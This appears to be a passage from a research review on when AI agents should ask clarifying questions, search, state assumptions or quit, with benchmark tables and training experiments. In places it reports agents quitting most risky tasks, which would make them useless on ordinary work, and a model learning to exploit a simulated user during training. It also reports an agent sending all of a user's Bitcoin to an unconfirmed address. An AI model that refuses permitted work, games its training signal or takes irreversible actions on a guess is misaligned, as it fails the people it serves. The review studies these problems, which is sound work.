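A language model then removed the same kinds of information from queries in three existing test sets, and the researchers checked the results. The shortened queries seem realistic, because when the researchers applied the method to their colleagues' final queries, GPT-4o could barely tell the shortened versions from the real first attempts. It was correct 58% and 54% of the time in two trials.

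Three agents answered both the complete and the shortened queries. A judge model scored every report on how well it met the need expressed in the complete query. The table gives the results for ResearchQA, the largest test set, when the shortened queries lacked all three kinds of information. The last three columns show what the agents did with those shortened queries.

| Agent | Score, complete query | Score, shortened query | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Showed no sign of noticing |
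|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 79% | 29% | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with the same tools | 61% | 22% | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 84% | 33% | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |

On the other two test sets, scores fell by between 26% and 53% of their original value. Missing scope and technical terms usually lowered scores more than missing preferences. For example, one question was about nebulised tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, for patients who bleed after a tonsillectomy. When the question didn't mention the operation, DR Tulu's report shifted towards bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 83% to 42%.

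Shortening the queries did not significantly change the share of cited documents that supported the reports' claims. For DR Tulu, the share was 50.9% with shortened queries and 50.5% with complete ones. For GPT-5.4, it was 68.8% and 70.9%. These shares are not high even with complete queries, but a reader who checked every citation would have found no more errors than usual in a report that answered the wrong question.

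The agents could not have known the missing details, so the scores measure what the user lost because the agent didn't ask, rather than how well it answered the query as written. Only GPT-5.4 asked questions with any regularity, and because nobody answered them, the test can't show how much they would have helped.

### Why more searching did not replace a question

When the query was incomplete, the agents in UNDERSPEC-DR switched between aspects of the topic more often, narrowed their searches less, and found more documents they had not already seen. But they didn't make more use of those documents when they wrote later searches. A smaller share of the words in their searches came from the user's query, and a larger share did not appear in the query, earlier searches or retrieved documents. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* attributes those words to what the models had learned in training,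 which amounts to guessing what people usually want. This evidence is indirect, because a shortened query has fewer words to copy, so the share taken from it would probably have fallen anyway.

Searching could not recover the missing detail because no document contained it. Medical papers can explain how to treat bleeding in the lungs or after a tonsillectomy, but an agent can't learn from them which one the user means. As with the question about the capital of Georgia, an agent that guesses wrong can still find good sources, which make its guess look better supported.

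InteractComp tests this problem directly. Annotators paired a little-known answer with a famous one that resembled it, then wrote a question using only what the two had in common. A simulated user held the details that identified the little-known answer and could reply only "yes", "no" or "I don't know". Deng and colleagues tested eight models with different sources of information:

| What the model could use | Average accuracy of eight models | GPT-5 |
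|---|---|---|
| Its memory only | 3.4% | 7.6% |
| Search | 7.9% | 9.5% |
| Questions to the user | 13.8% | 25.2% |
| Search and questions | 9.3% | 13.7% |
| The hidden details, supplied in full | 61.6% | 67.9% |

Seven of the eight models did worse when they could both search and ask questions than when they could only ask questions, and the eighth did equally well either way. The models had a limited number of turns and probably used too many of them searching. A search tool can therefore make an assistant less accurate if the assistant searches instead of asking a necessary question.

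The models failed in different ways. In 70.5% of the GPT-5 failures that Deng and colleagues analysed, the model had answered after asking few or no questions. Requiring it to ask eight questions first raised its accuracy from 20% to 40%. Claude Sonnet 4 gained much less from this requirement. In 87.8% of its failures, it had searched and asked questions but still chosen the wrong candidate, so it needed better questions more than it needed additional ones.

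Annotators revised any InteractComp question that at least two of three test models could answer without asking, so search alone was bound to do badly. The simulated user's yes-or-no replies also made asking harder than it would be with a person. When the simulated user could reply freely, GPT-5's accuracy with both search and asking available rose from 13.7% to 25.7%, still far below the 67.9% it reached with the full details. The models date from 2024 and 2025.

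In *When Search Agents Should Ask*, Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a more natural kind of search. Their benchmark, DiscoBench, has 211 tasks, mostly in Chinese, in which an agent must establish a chain of facts. Each chain has one to three ambiguous points, where several people, versions or ranking criteria might fit the description, or where the description contains an error. A simulated user has a clue to each one.

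Without any hint about ambiguity, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro did best, solving 43.1% of the tasks. It solved 71.4% when Tao and colleagues removed the ambiguity, and only 2.4% when they removed the search tool. The agent therefore needed both the user and the search tool, and had to switch between them at the right times.

Tao and colleagues also compared how nine models handled the same 146 ambiguous points. When the models searched and then asked the user, they resolved 93.4% on average. When they guessed instead, they were right 56.5% of the time after little searching and 51.9% after repeated searching.

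The models chose when to search, ask or guess, so these figures don't prove that extra searching made the guesses worse. The models may have searched more on harder points. The advantage of asking is much more convincing, because it was at least 29 percentage points for every model. Part of that advantage comes from the design, since Tao and colleagues wrote each clue to resolve the ambiguity.

Searching first can still show the agent what to ask, as the order history did in the shirt example. Models generally detected factual errors more easily than ambiguous names or criteria, probably because retrieved pages contradicted the errors. An agent that reads only about the first person who matches an ambiguous name will find no such contradiction.

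Reminding the models about ambiguity helped them notice more of these points. Across the ten models with usable results, the average F1 score for detecting ambiguity rose from 45.3% to 64.9%, but the share of tasks solved rose only from 28.6% to 33.7%. A model can also ask good questions but often fail to notice when one is needed. Without the reminder, Qwen3.6-Max asked just 0.07 questions per task, though nearly all of them were good.

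### Stopping as an alternative

If an assistant can neither find the missing information nor get it from the user, it can stop. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 144 risky tasks with incomplete instructions, using simulated tools, including ones for bank accounts, medical records and door locks. One prompt told the agent it could quit. A stricter prompt required it to quit if it lacked the information to act safely, unless it could first learn more through safe actions such as lookups.

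In one example, a user wants to send all their Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two. With the ordinary prompt, the agent sends everything to the first address. With the strict prompt, it stops and asks the user to confirm the address. Quitting in this experiment could therefore work much like asking, except that the task ended there and nobody tested what the agent would have done with the reply.

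On a scale from 0 to 3, the strict prompt raised the average safety score by 0.40 and lowered the average helpfulness score by only 0.03. Merely mentioning the option raised safety by 0.17. The effect varied widely between models:

| Model | Share of tasks it quit | Safety, before and after | Helpfulness, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | 1.01, 2.22 | 1.05, 1.03 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 0.89, 1.87 | 1.16, 0.85 |
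| GPT-5 | 12% | 1.78, 2.11 | 1.96, 1.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0.45, 0.41 | 0.78, 0.81 |

The safety gains are partly automatic, because an agent that quits before it does anything risky receives the full safety score. The small loss of helpfulness is more informative, but most of the models started with low helpfulness scores, so those scores could not fall much. The simulation was also designed to make agents fail, and on ordinary tasks an assistant that quit 72% of the time would be useless. A single language model, Qwen3-32B, assigned both scores and was also one of the models tested.

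Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge that quitting is a cruder response than asking. Quitting makes most sense when a mistake would be irreversible and nobody is available to answer, for example during an overnight job. GPT-5's results suggest that a more capable model can stay safe without stopping often, although it had less unsafe behavior to correct in the first place.

### Stated assumptions and several answers

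Questions also require the user to be there to answer them, a drawback these tests hardly measure. Someone who starts a research report and leaves for lunch might rather return to a report based on a stated assumption than to a question. They lose no time if the assumption is right, and otherwise they know what to correct.

The available evidence on stating assumptions is discouraging but weak. In three of the four conditions in UNDERSPEC-DR, reports that stated an assumption lost more of their score than reports by agents that showed no sign of noticing the gap. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* suggests that the agents may have noticed mainly the worst gaps, where any guess was likely to be wrong. If so, the statement itself did no harm. The scores also leave out the main benefit of stating an assumption, which is that it helps a reader tell when the report has missed the original need. The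 judge rated only how well the report met that need. A fair test would give real users the same report with and without the statement and measure how quickly they found the problem.

It probably matters a great deal when the agent states an assumption. Stating it on page 12 of a finished report saves little work, since the user has to read that far, rewrite the query and wait for another report. If the agent states the assumption before it starts searching, the user can correct it before any effort is wasted. The agent can also carry on if no reply comes, so this is a reasonable compromise when a wrong report would waste only time.

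An assistant can give an answer for each likely meaning of a request, which avoids both waiting for the user's reply and guessing what they meant. If a user asks for the capital of Georgia, the assistant can name both Tbilisi and Atlanta, and a clarifying question would take longer to read than that answer. None of these experiments compared this approach with asking, but it has two obvious limits.

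Covering several readings of a query works only if the right reading is among them. In UNDERSPEC-DR, the species name was removed from a question about the nets that a particular species of fungus uses to trap worms. DR Tulu responded by covering two kinds of fungal structure, but its score still fell from 75% to 25% because it no longer concentrated on the species the user needed. The number of possible answers also grows quickly. If a query has three independent gaps and each has three plausible answers, a complete response needs 27 versions, while three clarifying questions would be enough to identify the right one.

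An assistant can give several answers to an ambiguous request only when it is providing information. It can describe both evening flights to a traveller, but it shouldn't book both, and it can't send the same Bitcoin to two addresses. Before an action like that, stating an assumption protects the user only if the assistant waits long enough for them to object, in which case it might as well ask.

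## Training experiments that teach models when and what to ask

Stronger prompts seldom taught models when to ask, so researchers have also tried rewarding good questions and penalising bad ones in training. Good questions are hard to identify because their benefit appears only after the user has replied and the assistant has used the reply.

### Why ordinary training can favour guessing

Developers usually train assistants partly on preferences between single replies. A person ranks several possible next replies to a conversation, and a reward model often learns to predict those rankings so that it can score many more replies. Suppose a traveller asks for a later flight. One reply offers a seat at 21:40 tonight, and the other asks whether "later" means this evening or tomorrow. A rater who also assumed the traveller meant this evening will probably prefer the offer, because it looks complete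 and the rater doesn't see the booking that the question would have led to.

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suggest in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that this is why assistants so often settle on one reading of an ambiguous question. They call the explanation speculation and didn't examine how any company collects its data. Their evidence is indirect. Models did better when the researchers changed the labels to account for a later turn.

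Deng and colleagues found a related problem when they used their information-gain reward to train a small model that asks questions in simulated customer service. They trained another version with a reward from a language model that judged each question. On retail tasks, the kind used in training, the agent solved 18.3% with either version. On airline tasks, it solved 17.3% with the information-gain version but only 8.0% with the judge-trained version, compared with 14.3% when no questions were asked. There were only 50 airline tasks, so the two versions differ by four or five tasks. Still, the result suggests that questions a judge rates highly can be of little use to the agent.

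### Scoring a reply by what happens next

Zhang, Knox and Choi wait one more exchange before comparing a clarifying question with a direct answer. Each annotator answers the clarifying question, sees the model's final answer, and then judges whether the conversation succeeded. The score is the share of annotators who got the answer they expected. If the two options score the same, the method prefers the direct answer.

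Suppose five people ask who won the last football championship, and three mean soccer while two mean American football. A direct answer about soccer satisfies three of them. Asking which sport they mean can satisfy all five, so the question is preferred. If all five mean soccer, both replies satisfy everyone, and the tie rule selects the direct answer. Training on these labels can therefore teach a model to ask when people mean different things and otherwise to answer directly.

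The researchers simulated these annotators, using test sets that record the different answers people gave to the same question. They trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Compared with ordinary labels, the new labels improved the F1 score of the answers by 4–5% and the accuracy of decisions about whether to ask by 3%. These gains are modest, and the test allowed only one clarifying question before a short factual answer.

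*CollabLLM* (2025) extends the idea from one exchange to the rest of the conversation. Its training procedure has four steps:

1. The model writes a possible reply.
2. A simulator plays out ways the conversation could continue after that reply.
3. A scoring function rates each complete conversation against the user's overall goal.
4. Fine-tuning makes the model more likely to write replies that lead to better conversations.

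The reward for a reply is therefore the expected score of the whole conversation, so a clarifying question can earn a high reward even though it completes nothing. According to Pranav M R and colleagues, the score combines task performance, efficiency and engagement, and the researchers also tested the method with real users on open-ended writing tasks. Writing is a harder test than factual questions because people often change their minds as a draft develops, while a simulated user normally keeps the same goal.

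Two other methods learned from simulated conversations. STaR-GATE (2024) fine-tuned a model on conversations whose questions had made a good personalised answer more likely. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) point out in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that it selected whole conversations, so it could not identify which question had helped. Action-based contrastive self-training (ACT) taught a model to choose between actions by using pairs of replies in which one was the better choice, such as a question and a direct answer. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say in *CLEAT* that ACT renews its pairs by simulating conversations with the current model, but Li, Wu and Meng class it as an offline method that can't adapt as the model changes.

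### The information-gain reward

CIGAsk, the method that Li, Wu and Meng propose, scores each question much as Wang and colleagues score each search, by its effect on the probability of the correct answer:

reward for a question = log(probability with the reply) − log(probability without the reply)

In one example, a user asks for a company's operating loss carryforward, and the table lists figures for 2018 and 2019. Suppose the scoring model gives the correct figure a probability of 0.2, which rises to 0.8 once the user specifies 2019. The reward for asking which year the user meant would then be ln 0.8 − ln 0.2 = ln 4, or about 1.39. In the published transcript, CIGAsk asked which period the user meant and answered correctly. A model that relied on prompting asked for more context, and the user only repeated the request. That question would have received almost no reward, and the model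 gave a wrong figure.

The reward depends on a ratio, so a rise from 0.01 to 0.04 also earns 1.39, although the model would still almost certainly be wrong. CIGAsk keeps each reward between −0.5 and 2 and rewards the final answer separately.

Deng and colleagues use a similar formula but measure the probability of the user's complete goal, averaged over its tokens. They calculate those probabilities with the model they are training, so the scoring changes as the model learns, whereas CIGAsk uses a frozen copy. When Li, Wu and Meng scored with the current model instead, the F1 score of its answers on financial questions fell from 79.5% to 60.7%, and the share of ambiguous requests it asked about fell from 87% to 23%. However, each figure comes from a single training run, and Deng and colleagues' reward rose steadily during training without a frozen copy.

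Deng and colleagues trained a questioner with 1.7 billion parameters. Across five agents, it raised the average success rate from 23.6% to 27.3% and added 0.3 steps per task. An untrained questioner more than four times its size asked about twice as many questions and lowered the success rate from 23.6% to 23.0%.

One of those agents solved 17.8% of tasks when paired with the trained questioner, which asked 1.3 questions per task, and 18.1% when paired with DeepSeek-V3.1, a far larger model that asked 3.9. But that agent solved only 18.0% even when it had the user's full instructions. Most of its failures were therefore not caused by missing information, and better questions could not have helped much more.

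### A separate reward for whether to ask

Information gain can only reward a question that the model asks. CIGAsk starts from a model trained on example conversations, and that model never asked anything in the tests. If none of its attempts at a request contains a question, training has no good question to reinforce. Li, Wu and Meng therefore add a bonus or penalty that depends on whether the request was ambiguous:

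| | Ambiguous request | Clear request |
|---|---|---|
| The model asks | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| The model answers without asking | −0.3 | 0 |

If a model assigns probability p to a request being ambiguous, the expected bonus is 0.6p − 0.3 for asking and −0.3p for not asking. A model that maximised this bonus alone would therefore ask whenever p was above one-third. The threshold would rise to one-half if answering a clear request directly earned +0.3 instead of the zero in the table, so the zero encourages asking.

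The researchers removed each reward in turn to see what it contributed:

| Version of CIGAsk | F1 score of answers | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rewards | 79.5% | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| No information gain | 74.4% | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| No ambiguity bonus | 73.6% | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Neither | 68.3% | 8.7% | 3.5% |

Without the bonus, the model seldom asked questions, and a larger share of those it did ask failed. For example, it sometimes answered its own question without waiting for the user. Without the information-gain reward, the model still asked often, but its answers were less accurate.

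Only 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous, so even with the 26% rate, about 61% of the requests that prompted a question were clear. The F1 score doesn't reflect this, because a user who answers a needless question can still get the right answer. A developer who wanted fewer interruptions could increase the penalty for asking about clear requests, but the model would then probably miss more of the ambiguous ones.

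### Questions that a user can answer

A question about an important gap is useless if the user doesn't know the answer. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied this problem with software bug reports from which they had removed information. They call a question answerable if the shortened report lacks the information it requests but the full report contains it. A comparison of questions from GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano showed that answerable ones tended to request:

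- something the user can copy, such as an error trace, and not the order in which internal components run
- a precise fact, such as the installed version of Python, and not the best version to use
- a small piece of evidence, such as a ten-line script that shows the fault, and not a description of the whole system
- the result of something the user can do, such as run a test, and not a prediction of what a redesign would change.

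Each of these differences was fairly small. The researchers used them to design CLARITI, an 8-billion-parameter model that asks clarifying questions. Its training reward has four equally weighted parts. The first two penalise questions that the report already answers and questions that are generic or repetitive. The third is the share of questions that are answerable, and the fourth measures how relevant the requested information is to solving the task.

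To set the relevance weights, the researchers tested an agent on 700 shortened reports and estimated how closely each kind of information was associated with success. Error information had the strongest association, though the uncertainty ranges overlapped. Rewarding success directly would have been simpler but required a complete agent run, with up to 30 steps, for every set of questions during training.

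They then compared questioners on 250 tasks, with the same agent doing the repairs each time:

| Source of the questions | Tasks solved | Questions per task | Answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | 0 | – |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 33.9% |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 36.9% |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37.3% |
| CLARITI without the answerability reward | 24.4% | 2.5 | 34.1% |
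| CLARITI without the relevance reward | 32.0% | 2.2 | 39.0% |
| Full report, no questions | 41.6% | 0 | – |

CLARITI did about as well as GPT-5, solving three more tasks, but asked two fewer questions per task. Its advantage probably came from what it asked about, since 26% of its questions concerned the error itself, compared with 10% of GPT-5's. It wasn't much better at asking answerable questions, averaging about 1.1 per task compared with GPT-5's 1.9. For a report about unwanted spaces in a PDF, CLARITI asked for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output. GPT-5 asked, among other things, whether the spaces were explicit or came from the typesetting software, which the person reporting the problem might not know.

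Removing the answerability reward nearly eliminated the benefit of asking. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions harm the agent by filling its input with useless text. That may be part of the explanation, but the share of answerable questions fell by only three percentage points while the success rate fell by twelve. Before reinforcement learning, 38.2% of the questioner's questions were answerable, slightly more than for the finished CLARITI, but the agent solved only 24.2% of the tasks with its help. Answerability alone is therefore a poor guide to how useful a question is.

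### Comparing a question with carrying on

Huang and colleagues' CLEAT system estimates a question's value by comparing runs with and without it, based on what the agent does with the answer. The comparison is needed because an agent that succeeds after asking a question might have succeeded anyway.

During training, the software restarts a task several times from the same point, with the same hidden goal. In some runs it inserts a particular question, and in the others the agent continues without it and may ask its own questions. A small controller learns to predict the difference in average results between the two groups of runs, and the agent learns from the same runs. After training, the controller asks the question with the highest predicted value if that value is above zero.

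The value of a question changes as the agent learns. Suppose an agent succeeds 50% of the time by itself and 65% of the time after asking a question. If training raises both rates to 70%, the question is no longer worth asking. When Huang and colleagues stopped updating the controller early in training, scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points across six tests.

Huang and colleagues also tried using information gain to choose which questions to practise. This raised scores on four of the six tests compared with unguided practice, but lowered the airline score by 3.3 points and the telecom score by 2.0. Guidance based on the predicted effect on the task did better in all six. They suggest that informative questions may have used up turns the agent needed for the task. The result fits the earlier distinction between information gain and the value of information.

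A model's final results can improve even when it leaves some gaps in a request unresolved. On a set of requests with missing information, CLEAT answered 48% correctly but resolved every missing point in only 35%.

### Prompting compared with training

Huang and colleagues compared CLEAT with prompting, untrained rules and other training methods, all using Qwen3-4B. The first three columns show the share of tasks completed, and the last shows how often the model correctly judged whether a request needed clarification.

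| Method | Travel | Airline | Retail | Correct judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 26.7% | 23.8% | 20.9% | 65.7% |
| ReAct prompt | 28.7% | 26.7% | 24.5% | 71.0% |
| Value-of-information threshold, no training | 49.2% | 31.7% | 27.5% | 71.9% |
| Training on examples | 50.5% | 25.8% | 26.8% | 77.5% |
| Training on final results | 42.3% | 24.3% | 27.5% | 66.1% |
| Training on information gain | 43.8% | 25.0% | 18.0% | 66.7% |
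| CLEAT | 63.7% | 35.0% | 32.5% | 84.0% |

CLEAT had the highest average in all ten of Huang and colleagues' tests, although in a few its lead was smaller than the variation between training runs. Asking only when a question's estimated value passed a threshold required no training of the model, and it did better on airline tasks than any trained method except CLEAT. Training with Deng and colleagues' reward produced a lower score on retail tasks than the ordinary prompt did. Huang and colleagues implemented the competing methods themselves, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

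The CIGAsk experiments illustrate why prompting a small model often fails. When the prompt let the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 choose whether to ask, it asked about 41% of clear requests but only 33% of ambiguous ones. Its F1 score was 31.2% when it always answered directly and 17.7% when the prompt made it ask every time.

Larger models make better use of prompts. GPT-5 nearly matched CLARITI without special training, though it asked more questions, and DeepSeek-V3.1 slightly outperformed Deng and colleagues' questioner. Training therefore makes the most sense when a developer wants a small, cheap model or fewer questions. CIGAsk, CLARITI and CLEAT all use models with fewer than ten billion parameters, so these experiments don't show how much the same training would improve a leading commercial model.

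### Known answers, simulated users and new tasks

All of these rewards, like those for searching, need a known result to check against, such as a customer's full instructions or a complete bug report. Someone who wants help choosing a career may not have a settled goal for the questions to uncover. CIGAsk also needs each training request labeled as ambiguous or not, so the model learns the annotators' idea of ambiguity along with the skill of asking.

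A model can also learn to exploit the simulated user. If the simulator reveals everything in response to "Can you tell me more?", training gives the model no incentive to ask anything more specific. As in PROUR, Deng and colleagues prevented this with a simulator that answers only specific questions, but this can also discourage broad questions that a real customer would happily answer.

Zhang, Knox and Choi used one simulator for training and another for testing, which makes it harder for a model to succeed by exploiting one simulator's quirks. Li, Wu and Meng used GPT-4o for both in their main experiments, though they report that the main result held when a smaller open model simulated the user. A simulator can also be less helpful than a person. CLARITI's simulated user can only repeat what is in the full bug report, so it can't run a new test and send back the result as a programmer could.

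The evidence on transfer to new kinds of task is mixed. Deng and colleagues trained their questioner only on retail conversations, yet it raised the average success rate more on airline tasks (5.4 points) than on retail tasks (1.4 points). The airline gains ranged from 2 to 12 points depending on the agent. CLEAT also improved on two tests it was not trained on, and Elfeki and colleagues' training partly carried over between database and software tasks.

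CIGAsk may fail to detect most ambiguity when questions differ from those it was trained on. Li, Wu and Meng tested it on NQ Open, a set of real search queries, and describe its behaviour as conservative because it asked about only 9.4% of them. But Zhang, Knox and Choi report that annotators judged about 56% of the queries they examined from the same collection to be ambiguous. Li, Wu and Meng also retrained CIGAsk for each of its three main datasets, so its good scores there don't show that the skill transfers.

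### Training with a limited number of questions

Pranav M R and colleagues tested their trained assistant with people as well as simulated users. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid 1 to 15 details, and trained Qwen3-8B to recover them. The assistant could ask one question per hidden detail and then had to write a full description. Its reward was the share of hidden details in that description.

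Training raised the share recovered from 27.7% to 78.2% on new photographs. When the assistant couldn't ask anything, the share was about 14% both before and after training, so the improvement came from better questions rather than better guesses about what photographs usually contain.

The researchers also trained a version with simulated users who might stop answering at any time, expecting it to ask the most valuable questions first. With impatient users, this version recovered 65.9% of the details, slightly less than the 69.1% recovered by the version trained with patient users. When the assistants could choose how many questions to ask, they usually stopped too early, and the share of details recovered fell by 7 to 13 percentage points.

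In the preregistered study with people, 76 participants completed 456 rounds. They tried to describe a photograph well enough for an image generator to recreate it, and they could answer up to 15 questions from either the trained or the untrained assistant.

| Average per round | Untrained assistant | Trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in the questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
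| Time taken | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

With the trained assistant, participants got images closer to the photograph in less time and with fewer answers, which is good evidence that training an assistant with simulated users can help real ones. But participants had to read and write more, because its questions were about 21 words longer, so the number of questions doesn't fully measure the burden on users. The gains in similarity were also small in absolute terms, and the study didn't measure whether participants were happier with the images.

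Both assistants in this study kept asking questions until the participant stopped them or they reached the limit, so the study tested what to ask but not whether to ask. Participants could also look at the photograph throughout, which made long, detailed questions easier to answer than they would be for someone with only a vague idea of the picture they want.

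## Studies of people answering questions and supervising agents

Most of the experiments on clarifying questions described so far used simulated users. Real people may reply vaguely, leave out important details or approve an action without reading it, so studies with people are the best evidence of what clarifying questions and human oversight achieve in practice.

### Ask2Decide and the regret of not knowing a fact

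*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) combines a study of people with a benchmark called Ask2Decide, which has 43 planning tasks, such as routing deliveries, assigning nurses and blending sweets for the highest profit. The agent receives a short request and the organisation's records. An operator, either a person or a language model, has notes about facts the records lack, such as a truck that broke down this morning. The agent questions the operator, runs optimisation software and submits a plan. If the operator rejects the plan, the agent can revise it up to twice.

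The operator, like the simulated users in some of the training experiments, answers only specific questions, here about one object such as a vehicle. This makes the tasks harder than similar office work.

A solver, which is a program that finds the best possible plan, scores each plan against the true facts. A plan that nobody could carry out has a loss of 1. For any other plan, the loss is the fraction by which it falls short of the best one, up to a maximum of 1, so a route of 110 km has a loss of 0.1 if the best is 100 km. The solver also calculates the regret of each hidden fact, which is the loss that an agent risks even with the safest plan if it doesn't know whether the fact holds:

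regret = the smallest value, over all plans, of the larger of (loss if the fact holds, loss if it doesn't)

In one task, the agent plans door-to-door rides for two vehicles and tries to keep the total distance short. According to the records, vehicle 1 has until 11:40 to return, but today it must be back by 10:00. A plan that relies on the later time could fail completely. The best plan that meets the earlier deadline works either way, but if that deadline turns out not to apply, the route is 35.3% longer than necessary, which is a regret of 0.353.

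Vehicle 2 must also return early today, by 10:40. The same plan is best whether or not this is true, so the fact's regret is zero, even though it sounds just as important. Tang and colleagues call such a fact a twin, and 95 of the benchmark's 235 hidden facts are twins. An agent that asks about everything learns useful facts and twins equally often, but one that works out what could change its plan should learn useful facts more often than twins.

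The regret also depends on what else the agent knows:

| Fact missing from the records | Regret if the agent knows only the records | Regret if it knows all the other facts |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00 | 0.353 | 0.007 |
| No ride may take more than 25 minutes | 0 | 0.141 |
| Vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40 | 0 | 0 |

A fact can affect the result and still have zero regret. In the sweet-blending task, a change in the price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best blend, so asking about the price would not help. The price of maltose does change the best blend and has a regret of 0.093.

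Regret, unlike the value of information, can be calculated without probabilities. But the solver calculates it from the true fact, which the agent can't know before it asks. If vehicle 2 had been due back at 9:00, the best plan might have been different. So a question that uncovers a twin may still have been reasonable to ask, and the benchmark may penalize careful agents a little too much.

### How people answered the planning agent

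Nineteen participants played the operator in 79 sessions covering 22 of the tasks, and wrote 321 replies to an agent built on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They weren't experts in routing or staffing, so Tang and colleagues gave them the hidden facts, a check of each plan and an optional hint about which note a question concerned. The researchers compared the participants with a default simulated operator, a language model with the same notes and rules.

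After a wrong plan, 43% of the participants' replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of the simulated operator's. For example, a participant might write that the plan won't work but not mention that vehicle 1 has to be back by ten. The participants had the fact in front of them, so not knowing it can't explain most of the difference. Their replies were also shorter, averaging 24 characters compared with the simulated operator's 35.

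This matters for any assistant that acts first and relies on the user to correct it. In the earlier flight example, a corrected booking was worth 90 out of 100, but only if the traveller explained what was wrong. If the traveller said only "No, that's not right", the assistant would have to guess again or ask.

The effect on the finished plans was much smaller. With people, the first plan was infeasible in 32.9% of sessions and the last in 7.6%. With the default simulated operator, the figures were 48.5% and 6.1%. The last plan was infeasible in six of 79 sessions with people and four of 66 simulated runs, which is too few failures to show that either kind of operator led to better results.

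Tang and colleagues used the sessions to build a more realistic simulated operator. It left out the correcting fact in 48% of its replies after a wrong plan. Across 11 measures of reply style, it was about twice as close to the participants as the default operator. About 1% of its answers were wrong or invented.

### Which facts the models uncovered

Four models then attempted all 43 tasks with the calibrated operator. Their first plans were infeasible on 5–28% of tasks when they received all the facts at the start, and on 58–98% when they had to ask for them.

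| Model | Questions per task | First plan infeasible when it had to ask | Useful facts uncovered | Twins uncovered | Average loss, first and last plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 52% | 41% | 0.60, 0.42 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 39% | 32% | 0.80, 0.45 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 43% | 38% | 0.82, 0.45 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 3% | 0% | 0.98, 0.62 |

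The three models that asked regularly uncovered 39–52% of the useful facts and 32–41% of the twins before their first plan. Each model did each task only once, and the uncertainty ranges for the two kinds of fact overlap, so this slight preference for useful facts isn't certain. This preference disappeared on 17 of the larger tasks, where GPT-6.1 Sol asked more questions than on the smaller ones (11.2 per task) but learned 37% of the useful facts and 39% of the twins.

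The last column shows why Tang and colleagues score the first plan. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions, yet its average loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 after the operator rejected its plans, because each rejection revealed that something was wrong. Scoring only the last plan would make the model look better at gathering information than it was.

### How simulated users differ from people

Simulated users write longer messages than people do. In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations in which 107 crowd workers got help from language models with mathematics or with writing a document. In the mathematics conversations, people averaged 15.5 words per message, while GPT-4o averaged almost 90 when it played the student.

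The simulations became more realistic when the researchers gave GPT-4o a profile of a person, including how that person wrote and responded to feedback. The correlation between ratings based on simulated conversations and people's own ratings rose from 0.61 to 0.77 for mathematics and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents. However, the profiles came from conversations those people had already had, so a developer would need to study some real users first.

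Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customer in τ-bench with 451 adults, mostly English speakers in the United States. They covered all 165 tasks and served as the comparison for 31 simulated customers. GPT-4o's messages illustrate the differences:

| Share of messages | People | GPT-4o as the customer |
|---|---|---|
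| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Uncertain | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers also tended to give names, email addresses and order numbers all at once, so the agent had less to ask about. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with people and on up to 77.8% with simulated customers. It looked better with most of the general-purpose models as customers than it did with people. When Zhou and colleagues prompted one of these models to behave more like the people they had observed, its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

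The automatic scores also differed from participants' judgments. τ-bench counts a task as solved if the final database matches the expected one. Participants considered 70.6% of the failed conversations successful, and 33% of the passed ones unsuccessful or only partly successful. Participants couldn't inspect the database, so some may have missed real errors, and this version of τ-bench also contains known mistakes. Still, a higher τ-bench score doesn't necessarily mean that customers would be more satisfied.

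Simulations can also make an agent look worse than it is. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited roughly 340 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, who each attempted four of 18 retail tasks with an agent built on GPT-4o. On tasks the agent had failed in all five simulated runs, it succeeded with 30.8% of the US participants. On tasks it had completed in three of the five runs, it succeeded with only 39.0%. Chance probably explains part of the rise from 0% to 30.8%, since an agent will tend to do better on another try at tasks picked because it failed them five times. Chance is a less likely explanation for the drop from 60% to 39.0%.

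The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of those with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%. Results from simulated users were also less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English, so a developer who tested only with simulated users could miss this gap.

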